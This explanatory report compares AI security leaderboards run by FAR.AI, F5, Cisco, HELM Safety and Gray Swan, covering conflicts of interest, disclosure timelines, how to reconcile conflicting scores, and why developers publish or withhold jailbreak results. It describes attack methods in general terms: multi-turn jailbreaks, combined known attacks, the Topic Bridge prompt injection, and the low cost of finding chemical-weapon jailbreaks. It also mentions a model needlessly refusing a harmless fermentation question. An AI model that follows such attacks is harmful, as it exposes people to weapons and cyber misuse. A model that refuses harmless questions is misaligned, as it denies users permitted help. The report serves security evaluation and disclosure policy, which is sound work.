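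While a benchmark is in development, MLCommons has a policy of testing only open-weight models and not naming them. For the jailbreak draft, the team started with the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models on the leaderboard now called Arena. It aimed to test as many as possible, skipped any that failed to run, and didn't make sure that each one worked properly. Naming the models could therefore have been unfair to developers whose models ran badly for technical reasons.

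Leaving the models unnamed makes sense for a trial of the method, but the results are of little use to a buyer, and outsiders can't compare them with other tests of the same models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a similar objection in *HELM Safety* after a British government institute published results for five models without naming them. Their Stanford University leaderboard named all 24 models it tested.

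FAR.AI's leaderboard named every model and included only closed ones, almost the reverse of AILuminate's draft. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version while it worked out a fair standard, and promised to add them soon.

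Once a test is reliable enough to rank models, I think the operator should name any released model without asking permission, because developers could otherwise opt out of bad results. The operator should still tell the developer before publication and give it time to point out mistakes.

### Conflicts of interest

Every kind of operator has some reason to prefer one result over another.

| Kind of operator | Documented funding or access | How it could affect the results |
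|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as FAR.AI | Mostly grants, with some paid work for developers allowed | It might go easy on clients, or exaggerate dangers to attract donors |
| Industry consortium, such as MLCommons | Sponsors, with developers in the working group | Members might favour tests on which they do well |
| Security vendor, such as Cisco or F5 | The vendor's own business | Weak scores might help it sell protection |
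| Competition run with laboratories and governments, such as Gray Swan's | Partners help to design the tests | Partners might learn about the tests early or influence what they cover |

FAR.AI publishes more detail than most about its arrangements with AI developers. Its consulting policy, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, allows no more than 10% of its annual revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. It keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right.

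FAR.AI may agree to keep tests of unreleased models secret, but not to any limit on what it can say about public ones. A revenue cap can't stop a developer that pays for a private test from learning how FAR.AI attacks models, fixing those weaknesses and then ranking higher on the public leaderboard. The product would be more secure against those attacks, but a competitor that hadn't paid would be at a disadvantage. FAR.AI could deal with this by stating beside each entry whether the developer was a recent client.

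Grants can create conflicts too. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI's main supporters include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Claude and GPT models did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly, so the results don't follow the funding in any simple way.

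Security vendors have an interest in persuading companies that models need extra protection. But in July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) reported scores on its own leaderboard, where higher is better, that ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. A vendor that only wanted to frighten customers would probably not have given any model such a high score.

Vendors can also make valid criticisms of their competitors. Cisco, which runs its own leaderboard, argues that AILuminate and other common tests send only one message and therefore underestimate the danger from persistent attackers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their jailbreak test. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument, but the argument holds up.

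Gray Swan's competitions involve outside partners, including Anthropic, which helped develop the newer prompt injection benchmark on which its own models ranked first. Its models may have done well because Anthropic knew what kinds of attack to expect, or because it has worked harder on this problem. A new test that Anthropic had no part in designing would help distinguish between these explanations.

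Gray Swan says its tracker publishes every result, which would stop the company from quietly dropping a partner's bad score. Readers could check this claim more easily if Gray Swan announced each model before testing it.

Operators should publish their main funders, the approximate share of income from each, any paid work they do for ranked developers, and who saw the test before it ran. A conflict of interest alone is not evidence that a score is wrong, but these disclosures let readers decide which scores most need a second test.

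### Giving developers a chance to reply

Before publishing its leaderboard, FAR.AI sent leading developers an unredacted version of its report so they could correct factual errors and use the findings to improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected developers full transcripts of the successful jailbreaks.

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and announced the leaderboard on 29 July, so xAI, which develops Grok, had at most 16 days to act before the announcement. In ordinary cybersecurity, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fixed period, which Goel and colleagues describe as typically 30, 60 or 90 days.

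A shorter wait is easier to justify if the public report leaves out the working attacks. An operator that waited for a full repair might never publish, because jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than many software flaws. A developer can block one prompt and leave dozens of variations working.

A firm publication date also matters because developers respond differently to private warnings. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak, one developer replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another gave a similar finding its highest priority. Shared severity ratings could reduce this disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they help the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

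A leaderboard could handle replies and disputes as follows:

1. The operator sends the developer its results, the full transcripts and a publication date at least 30 days away. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the weakness.
2. The developer has 14 days to report errors, such as a wrong model version or a harmless response counted as a jailbreak.
3. The operator corrects any errors and publishes a list of the changes with the results. The developer can add a short reply, which the operator doesn't edit except to remove dangerous details.
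4. If they still disagree, three outside reviewers examine the evidence. None of them may work for the operator, the developer or one of its competitors.

For instance, if xAI argued that the judge had wrongly counted some responses from Grok, the reviewers could label a random sample without knowing the judge's verdicts. They could order a correction, but they couldn't remove an accurate score just because it was embarrassing. Terminal-Bench already lets submitters challenge findings of cheating, but its own operators decide what happens after a removal.

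### Letting outsiders check without helping attackers

FAR.AI describes its method and the types of attack in its public report, but redacts details that might help someone misuse a model. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version, but must give their name, organisation and intended use.

MLCommons is more secretive about its jailbreak test. Goel and colleagues refuse to publish the attacks or name the papers they came from, but they describe the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems, who can therefore learn much more than independent researchers can. The team is preparing to publish results for broad families of attacks and is considering controlled access for researchers.

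Secrecy protects the public less when attacks are already easy to find. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says someone could find the components of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. Naming those components would give attackers little help, but a list of the combinations that reliably break a particular model would save them time and money, so FAR.AI has good reason to withhold it.

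FAR.AI's arrangement seems better to me because it lets some outsiders look for mistakes. But the operator still decides who counts as an "established" researcher, which could exclude students or critics. FAR.AI could reassure readers by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses, and why. It should also record who received each copy, since the full report could give one developer working attacks on a competitor's model.

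Some checks don't require sharing the attacks widely. An independent reviewer could choose 200 transcripts at random, label them in a secure setting and publish only the judge's error rate. If the judge got 10 of the 200 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. This would test the scoring, but it couldn't show whether the operator had chosen strong enough attacks.

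### Closing a leaderboard

Operators also have to decide what happens when a test becomes too easy, its hidden prompts leak or the money runs out. Papers with Code, a website owned by Meta, collected results from thousands of machine learning papers and ranked them by benchmark. Meta closed it in July 2025. Copies of much of the data survive, but links to the rankings no longer lead to them, so readers can't easily check papers that cited them.

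Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, a month after correcting its mathematics scores. It left the results and detailed records of models' answers online, so researchers can still study the leaderboard and could rescore answers if they found another fault.

An operator can also retire one test without closing the whole site. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* keeps 14 older tests in a separate "legacy" section, including earlier versions of tests it still uses. Readers can see which scores are out of date and still read how the company produced them.

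A closed security leaderboard should preserve:

- the final ranking and all earlier versions, with dates
- the exact models, safeguards, settings and attempt budgets
- the attacks, the models' full responses and the judge's verdicts
- the scoring program and the judge's instructions
- corrections, developers' replies and unresolved disputes
- the old web addresses, with a clear notice that the leaderboard has closed

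The full responses are especially important when the judge is a closed model. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini as its judge, which OpenAI could withdraw at any time. Nobody could then repeat the original scoring, but a researcher with the saved responses could score them again with another judge.

The attacks and harmful responses can't simply go into a public archive, because some of the attacks may still work on models that people use. The operator should name a custodian in advance, such as a university or government institute, and pay for several years of storage while it still has money. The custodian would decide who gets access and review the restrictions each year. Many old jailbreaks will eventually stop being useful, but instructions for making a weapon could remain dangerous long after the model that wrote them is retired.

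## Comparing leaderboards that rank the same models differently

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 entered F5 Labs' Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) with a score of 65.35 out of 100, more than 25 points behind the three Claude models at the top. About four weeks later, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attack combinations against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. A buyer who saw only one of these results might reject the model or think it was among the safest available, depending on which result they saw.

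Both results could be right. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Before comparing ranks, a reader should check these points in order:

1. Find the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the date of the test.
2. Check what the attackers wanted and what kinds of attack they used.
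3. Check whether the developer's filters were on.
4. Find out how many tries the attacker had.
5. Find out who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge was wrong.
6. Work out what the score counts and how the operator combines its parts.
7. Check whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would explain.
8. Compare the order of the models that appear on both leaderboards, and ignore the rest.

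The fourth and sixth points can overlap, because some tests require an attack to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that an attack's success rate can be much lower when a prompt must succeed ten times instead of once. A prompt that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of working ten times in a row.

| | F5's CASI | Cisco | FAR.AI | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with new prompts each month | Single messages and longer conversations | Fixed jailbreaks for weapons and cyber requests | Mostly plain requests, plus tests of bias and needless refusal |
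| Developer's filters | Not given in the monthly tables | None added, but some can't be switched off | On | Not reported separately |
| Judge | Not given in the monthly tables | Cisco's own labelling process | GPT-5.4-mini | Two language models in version 1.0 |
| Score | Index weighted by severity and complexity | Average of two resistance rates | Number of universal jailbreaks and cost of finding one | Average of five benchmarks |

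### GPT-5.5 on CASI and FAR.AI's leaderboard

The dates account for part of the disagreement. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, and by 6 July its CASI score had risen to 78.47. F5 Labs called this the month's most dramatic improvement but didn't explain it.

F5's other figures for GPT-5.5 also changed. The model's capability score rose by 12 points, while the scores of the other five models that appeared in both top tens fell by about 6 to 8. The price implied by F5's cost figure more than tripled. F5 may have tested a different version or setting in June, or it may have corrected the entry.

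The scores also measure different things. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes an index that weights simple and complex attacks differently and considers the easiest, cheapest way to break a model. The article gives no equation, so readers can't convert a CASI score of 65.35 into a share of attacks resisted. FAR.AI sets its threshold for a universal jailbreak at 75% of requests, so it would report zero universal jailbreaks even if every attack worked on 60% of requests.

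That probably didn't happen with GPT-5.5, though, because attacks on it rarely succeeded in FAR.AI's preliminary runs. A more likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests. CASI covers a wider range of harmful or policy-violating output, while Timm and colleagues chose areas that include bioweapons and hacking, the two where developers have worked hardest on safeguards.

CASI also includes prompt injections, which FAR.AI doesn't test. In June, F5 Labs (2026) added one called Topic Bridge, which uses an invented conversation to move gradually from the user's subject to the attacker's instruction. Topic Bridge might have lowered GPT-5.5's score, but F5 hasn't published the model's results for each attack.

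The two leaderboards mostly agree on the models they both include. In June, CASI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 91.62, GPT-5.5 at 65.35, Grok 4.3 at 26.99 and the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 19.14. FAR.AI's first round covered the same four models, though possibly a different version of Gemini, and found universal jailbreaks only for Grok and Gemini. GPT-5.5 and Claude were therefore more resistant than Grok and Gemini on both leaderboards.

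### Grok 4.5 did badly on both

The F5 Labs and FAR.AI leaderboards had similar results for a model at each extreme. In August, F5 Labs gave Grok 4.5 a CASI score of 45.20, the lowest of 31 models, and in mid-July FAR.AI's random search had found more universal jailbreaks for it than for any other model. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on CASI in August, and FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for it.

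The agreement on Grok 4.5 is good evidence of a real weakness, because the two organisations used different attacks and scoring methods. It doesn't show how Grok 4.5 would handle a type of attack that neither tried.

Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 is harder. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, but its August score was 70.28. Grok 4.5 scored 25 points lower than Grok 4.3 in August, but a reader who compared its August score with Grok 4.3's July score would think it had scored 29 points higher.

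FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 in four of five domains, which fits the August comparison better. But FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 around the time of F5's two lowest scores for that model. F5 doesn't explain the 54-point rise. The simplest explanation is that its test changed between July and August, although xAI may also have strengthened Grok 4.3.

### Did the Qwen models change, or did the test?

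Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models make this question easier to investigate because anyone can download them. Between May and June, CASI scores fell by 14.8 points for the 397B version, 17.7 for the 122B and 11.0 for the 27B. The 397B version's score then recovered completely.

| CASI score in 2026 | 7 May | 3 June | 6 July | 6 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
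| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

All seven models that were in the top ten in both May and June lost points, and all six that were there in both July and August gained points. A change to the test is a much more likely explanation than several unrelated developers weakening their safeguards in one month and strengthening them in another.

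F5 also publishes an Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), for which AI agents attack a model over several steps and adapt as they go. All three Qwen models gained slightly on ARS in June. ARS and CASI measure different abilities, but the gains are further evidence that the models themselves hadn't become much weaker.

F5 regularly adds new attacks to CASI, and a new set can change scores substantially. In August 2025, F5 attributed a 12.5% fall in average scores to a set of 10,000 prompts written by AI agents. Topic Bridge could also explain some of the fall in June 2026, but it doesn't explain the recovery that August unless F5 also removed or reweighted some attacks.

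F5 suggests that large changes in a model's score could also come from changes made by its developer. *The Small Model Cliff* (F5 Labs, 2026) notes that some developers update a model without changing its name, and *The authority trap* (F5, 2026) adds that they can also change filters and hidden instructions. This might explain why Gemini 3 Pro's score moved by 55.7 points between February and May. It is less convincing for Qwen, since Alibaba can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. But if F5 used a hosted copy, the hosting company could have changed how it ran the model.

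F5 could settle the question by running the May and June attacks on one downloaded copy of Qwen3.5-397B. If the scores again came out near 92 and 78, the change in the test would explain the difference. Until F5 publishes such a comparison, readers should compare CASI scores only within the same month.

The date on a table isn't always the date of every test in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ARS of 94.57 in eight consecutive monthly tables, so F5 presumably carried the result forward. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's, which looks like a copying error.

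The published top ten can also omit high-scoring models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from F5's April table, although F5 later gave it a score of 98.43 for that month, higher than the listed leader's. A model's rank can therefore improve because F5 has stopped listing an older competitor.

According to F5 Labs, the latest table, from November, ranks Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31. The table labels Grok 4.7 "High" and Claude Fable 5.1 "Max Effort", which makes the reasoning setting much easier to match. It also shows why readers shouldn't assume a new Grok model has the same weaknesses as Grok 4.5.

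### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco's leaderboard score gives equal weight to resistance to single messages and resistance over a conversation. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley label scores of 85 or more "Excellent", 70 to 84 "Good", 50 to 69 "Fair" and anything lower "Poor".

A Cisco study from May 2026 reports results for single-message and multi-turn attacks separately for 15 closed models. It tested each model with 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 attacks that could adapt over several turns. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

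| Model | Single-message success | Multi-turn success | Combined score implied by Cisco's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 86.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 54.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 53.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 38.8 |

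Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite would get almost the same combined score despite having opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.4 would count as "Excellent" even though nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks against it worked. A company building a chatbot should therefore look at the multi-turn result before the combined score.

The attacks Cisco used, or the way it counted them, must explain why Nova Lite's multi-turn rate is lower than its single-turn rate. An attacker with several turns could always begin with a message that works on its own, so the lower rate doesn't mean that longer conversations make the model safer.

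Separating the two kinds of attack also explains an apparent disagreement between Cisco and F5. F5's April CASI table ranked GPT-5.4 above its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, but in Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against either of them. F5's ARS, which also uses attacks with several steps, ranked GPT-5.4 below both, consistent with Cisco's result.

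Cisco's and F5's results seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes models more secure. In Cisco's test, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points. In June, F5 reported that reasoning versions of models reliably scored worse, and it gave Grok 4.20 a score of 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without. F5 suggested that attackers can exploit a model's reasoning, and said the Topic Bridge attack was designed to do this.

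That explanation is a guess. F5's own October 2025 results showed the opposite, with Grok 4 Fast scoring 80.69 with reasoning and 70.65 without. The models and attacks differed between tests, so the safest conclusion is that reasoning can greatly change a security score in either direction. Running both Cisco's and F5's attacks on the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one model would show whether the attacks explain the difference.

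### What HELM Safety adds

Stanford University's HELM Safety averages five benchmarks with equal weight, including one for social bias and one that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. A high average can therefore hide poor resistance to harmful requests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recorded an average of 0.84 out of 1 for Grok-4, even though the model scored only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. Its average on the other four benchmarks was about 0.95.

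HELM's HarmBench score doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks either. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains that HELM sends each request directly, whereas the original benchmark used 16 attack methods. It also lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Another HELM component, described in Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, replays old conversations that people wrote to attack earlier models.

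Adding a jailbreak to a test can change how models rank. In an early experiment, Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench with and without an automated jailbreak. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third on the plain requests and sixth under attack, while the smaller Llama 3 model moved from sixth to third. Scores were 25.9% worse under attack on average.

This helps explain why, in November 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HELM Safety (0.98 to 0.97) but much lower on CASI (80.31 to 95.86). A model that is very good at refusing plain requests can still be easier to jailbreak than another model.

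### When a difference in rank is too small to matter

Six models in Cisco's study had multi-turn attack success rates between 11.16% and 13.53%. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so the gap between the lowest and highest rates is about 1.1 standard errors, and the models' order could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several attacks often came from the same conversation.

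Judges also make rankings less stable, mainly in the middle. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions and ranked six models with each. The safest and least safe models stayed in place, but some of the four in between swapped positions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied the scoring of 13 models, with one model's rank spanning nine positions.

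Rankings may also differ because they cover different risks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks covering direct misuse, prompt injection and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. A buyer could learn very little about any one of the risks from an average of those four ranks.

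### Claims that the leaderboards can support

Cisco states that it doesn't guarantee the security of any model it ranks, and F5 describes its scores as comparative measures rather than permanent certifications. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety can't designate a model as safe. The evidence supports the narrow claims in the middle column.

| Leaderboard | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
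| F5's CASI | Grok 4.5 scored lower than Grok 4.3 in August 2026 | xAI made Grok 4.3 much safer between July and August |
| Cisco | Grok 4.1 Fast resisted these multi-turn attacks better with reasoning on | Reasoning makes models more secure |
| FAR.AI | The test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among 1,500 combinations | Nobody can jailbreak GPT-5.5 |
| HELM Safety | GPT-5 scored higher than Grok-4 on plain harmful requests | GPT-5 resists jailbreaks better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
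| CASI and FAR.AI together | GPT-5.5 did better than Grok 4.3 on two different tests | GPT-5.5 is safer than Grok 4.3 in every product |
| Any of the four | Model A resisted these attacks better than model B | Model A is secure |

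## Why developers report or withhold security results

The four leaderboards above test models whether or not the developers agree, but much of what buyers know about a model's security comes from its developer, who decides what to publish and when. Economists have long studied the same decision in companies that know more about their products than buyers do.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller often can't profit from hiding what it knows. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), illustrates the argument with a manager who wants to sell a firm. The same steps apply to a developer selling a model.

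Suppose the security of the models on the market is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay more for a more secure model, and any score a developer publishes is true. If nobody publishes, buyers assume every model is average and value it at 50. A developer whose model scores 80 therefore publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. Buyers then know that the models without published scores lie between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 therefore publish too, and buyers value the remaining models at 12.5. This continues until only a developer at 0 has no reason to publish.

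In practice, publishing costs something. If the cost is worth 10 points, a developer at the threshold *t* does equally well either way:

*t* − 10 = *t* / 2

A developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when what it gets by publishing equals the average value of the silent models, which happens at a score of 20. Developers above 20 publish, those below stay silent, and buyers value the silent models at 10. Doubling the cost of publishing doubles the threshold, and at a cost of 50 points nobody publishes.

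According to Jiang, full disclosure requires that disclosing is free and that buyers know the seller has the information. Buyers must also draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent. The table shows how widely sellers stay silent when these conditions fail.

| Situation | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|
| Publishing is free and buyers distrust silence | Only those at 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 points | Those below 20 |
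| It costs 10 points, and half the buyers assume a silent model is average | Those below about 47 |
| It costs 10 points, and half the developers have no result | Those with a result below about 52 |

In the third row, silence is worth the average of 50 and *t*/2, because half the buyers ignore the silence. In the fourth row, buyers can't tell a developer that never ran the test from one that hid a bad score. The untested models average 50, which raises the value of silence. Even a developer with a slightly above-average result can do better by saying nothing.

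People seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which one player could reveal a number to another or withhold it. Players revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many of the players on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. A company buying an AI agent gets very little such feedback, because it buys rarely and may never learn about an attack.

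The example also assumes that everyone uses the same test. If developers can choose the attacks, the number of attempts allowed and the safeguards, nearly all of them can publish a true number that looks good. Buyers will learn to discount such numbers, and a developer with excellent security will gain less from publishing its own.

The best performers sometimes don't disclose their results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. A developer with a strong reputation might likewise see no need to prove itself, so withholding a result doesn't always mean it was bad.

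### Gains and costs for an AI developer

A good security score can win customers who worry about prompt injection, and it might eventually help developers win government contracts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that public bodies could require models they buy to meet its Minimal Standard. A buyer that refuses untested models places zero value on a model with no published score. In the example above, developers selling only to such buyers would publish any score above 10, instead of only scores above 20.

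Legal exposure, however, can discourage developers from reporting results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, and suggest that this gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, but later backed away from it. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability made any developer ignore a report.

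A known weakness can also bring political trouble. In June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government cut off access to it over an alleged jailbreak involving cyberattacks. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts were requests for defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If that's right, Anthropic lost weeks of sales over behaviour that many customers wanted.

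Strong safeguards can put off customers too. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Some buyers might take a very high security score as a sign that the product refuses too much.

Publishing scores can also tell attackers which model is weakest, but the scores alone don't save them much. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools could find a chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $100 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $300, so trying both models would be cheap. Details of the successful attacks would help attackers far more, but a developer can leave them out of its report, as FAR.AI did.

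### When somebody else publishes the score

Suppose an operator starts testing every model in the example and publishes accurate scores at its own expense. Buyers had valued silent developers at 10, so one that scores 5 falls to 5 and one that scores 15 rises to 15. A developer that scores 80 is still valued at 80 and saves the 10 points it used to spend on publishing. Only developers that score below 10 are worse off, but real developers also have reason to object because an operator can get a score wrong.

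Some leaderboard operators test models themselves, so buyers can compare models even if the developers publish nothing. Gray Swan says that it runs each new model on its benchmarks, and by late November 2026 its tracker had reports on 78 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time in chemical misuse tests and 6.2% in biological ones. Artificial Analysis combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

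Developers have less reason to hide results when the operator runs the test, but more reason to fit their defences to it. FAR.AI somewhat encourages this, since Timm and colleagues point out that their method of combining known attacks could produce millions of prompts for building safeguards. A developer that used these prompts would probably stop many real attacks, but its score could improve more than its resistance to attackers who adapt.

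Developers have already concentrated their defences on the risks that drew outside attention. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted biological jailbreaks far better than chemical ones. Gleave says this is because voluntary commitments had focused on biology, so everyone started there. He adds that harmless and dangerous requests are easier to tell apart in biology, so outside attention is only part of the explanation.

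### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Many developers describe a new model and its tests in a system card or model card, and some also publish security results on their own websites. Anthropic's page on prompt injection defences gives results for its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
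|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

Anthropic showed that its original safeguards had made little difference against this attacker. The result was unflattering, but readers saw it beside the much better numbers for their replacement. Anthropic also used its own attacker, so the figures can't be compared with another company's.

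Anthropic has published at least one unfavorable result. In the personal blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, cozypet writes that the company's evaluations showed Opus 4.8 on its own to be less resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, although other safeguards still protected the finished product well. Hiding the decline would have been awkward, because a developer that has reported a test for one model can't easily pretend to have no result for the next, and readers can infer more from an omission when reporting has been regular.

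Developers whose models score best also tend to publish comparisons with rivals. The Decoder reported that on the Gray Swan benchmark Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, attacks on competing models succeeded up to 92% of the time. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5, which also came first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included Gray Swan results that favoured GPT-5.

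This is roughly what Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts for a developer with good news. Rivals also gain less by withholding their scores, because the leader publishes them. But the leader chooses which test to report and when, and a developer that came fourth on it has no similar reason to advertise the result.

Some developers published reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A late report still helps researchers, but early customers have to choose without it. They can't know whether the developer has bad results or just hasn't finished writing.

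Developers also control much of what outsiders can say. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite ways to report jailbreaks. Both ran programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that paid researchers but required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms barred researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless it gave permission. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

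Google's stated reason was that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which doesn't suit a programme for reporting individual flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. He had no way to find out whether the company acted on his report.

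Outside pressure can make developers' reporting programmes more open. After the government cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic set up an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic kept stricter terms in its programme for weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing is consistent with that.

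### What transparency indices measure

Several groups grade developers on how much they disclose or how well they manage risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The index changed its questions and added companies between the two editions, so the fall doesn't mean that each company became more secretive. Because the index covers everything from training data to a model's effects on society, a developer could raise its score without publishing any attack success rates.

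The Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. That same summer, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Google's model but none for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The grade measures how a company assesses risk, so it can't replace a security test.

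A score can also be missing because the evaluator did not run the model. The institute also uses Stanford's HELM Safety scores. When it retrieved them on 3 November 2025, there were no results for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. HELM's operators choose which models to run, so treating these gaps as a sign of bad results would penalise the two developers for Stanford's decision.

*Evaluation Cards* shows which details are missing instead of assigning letter grades. The typical benchmark in its collection had only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for, and no benchmark in the collection linked to a preregistered plan. Much of this information would have to come from whoever built or ran the test, so developers are only partly to blame for the gaps.

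### Does publication change safeguards?

Anthropic said the results of FAR.AI's leaderboard reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said they were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity, and that the company was always working to improve its protections. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't comment when a journalist asked. No company publicly promised a specific change because of the ranking.

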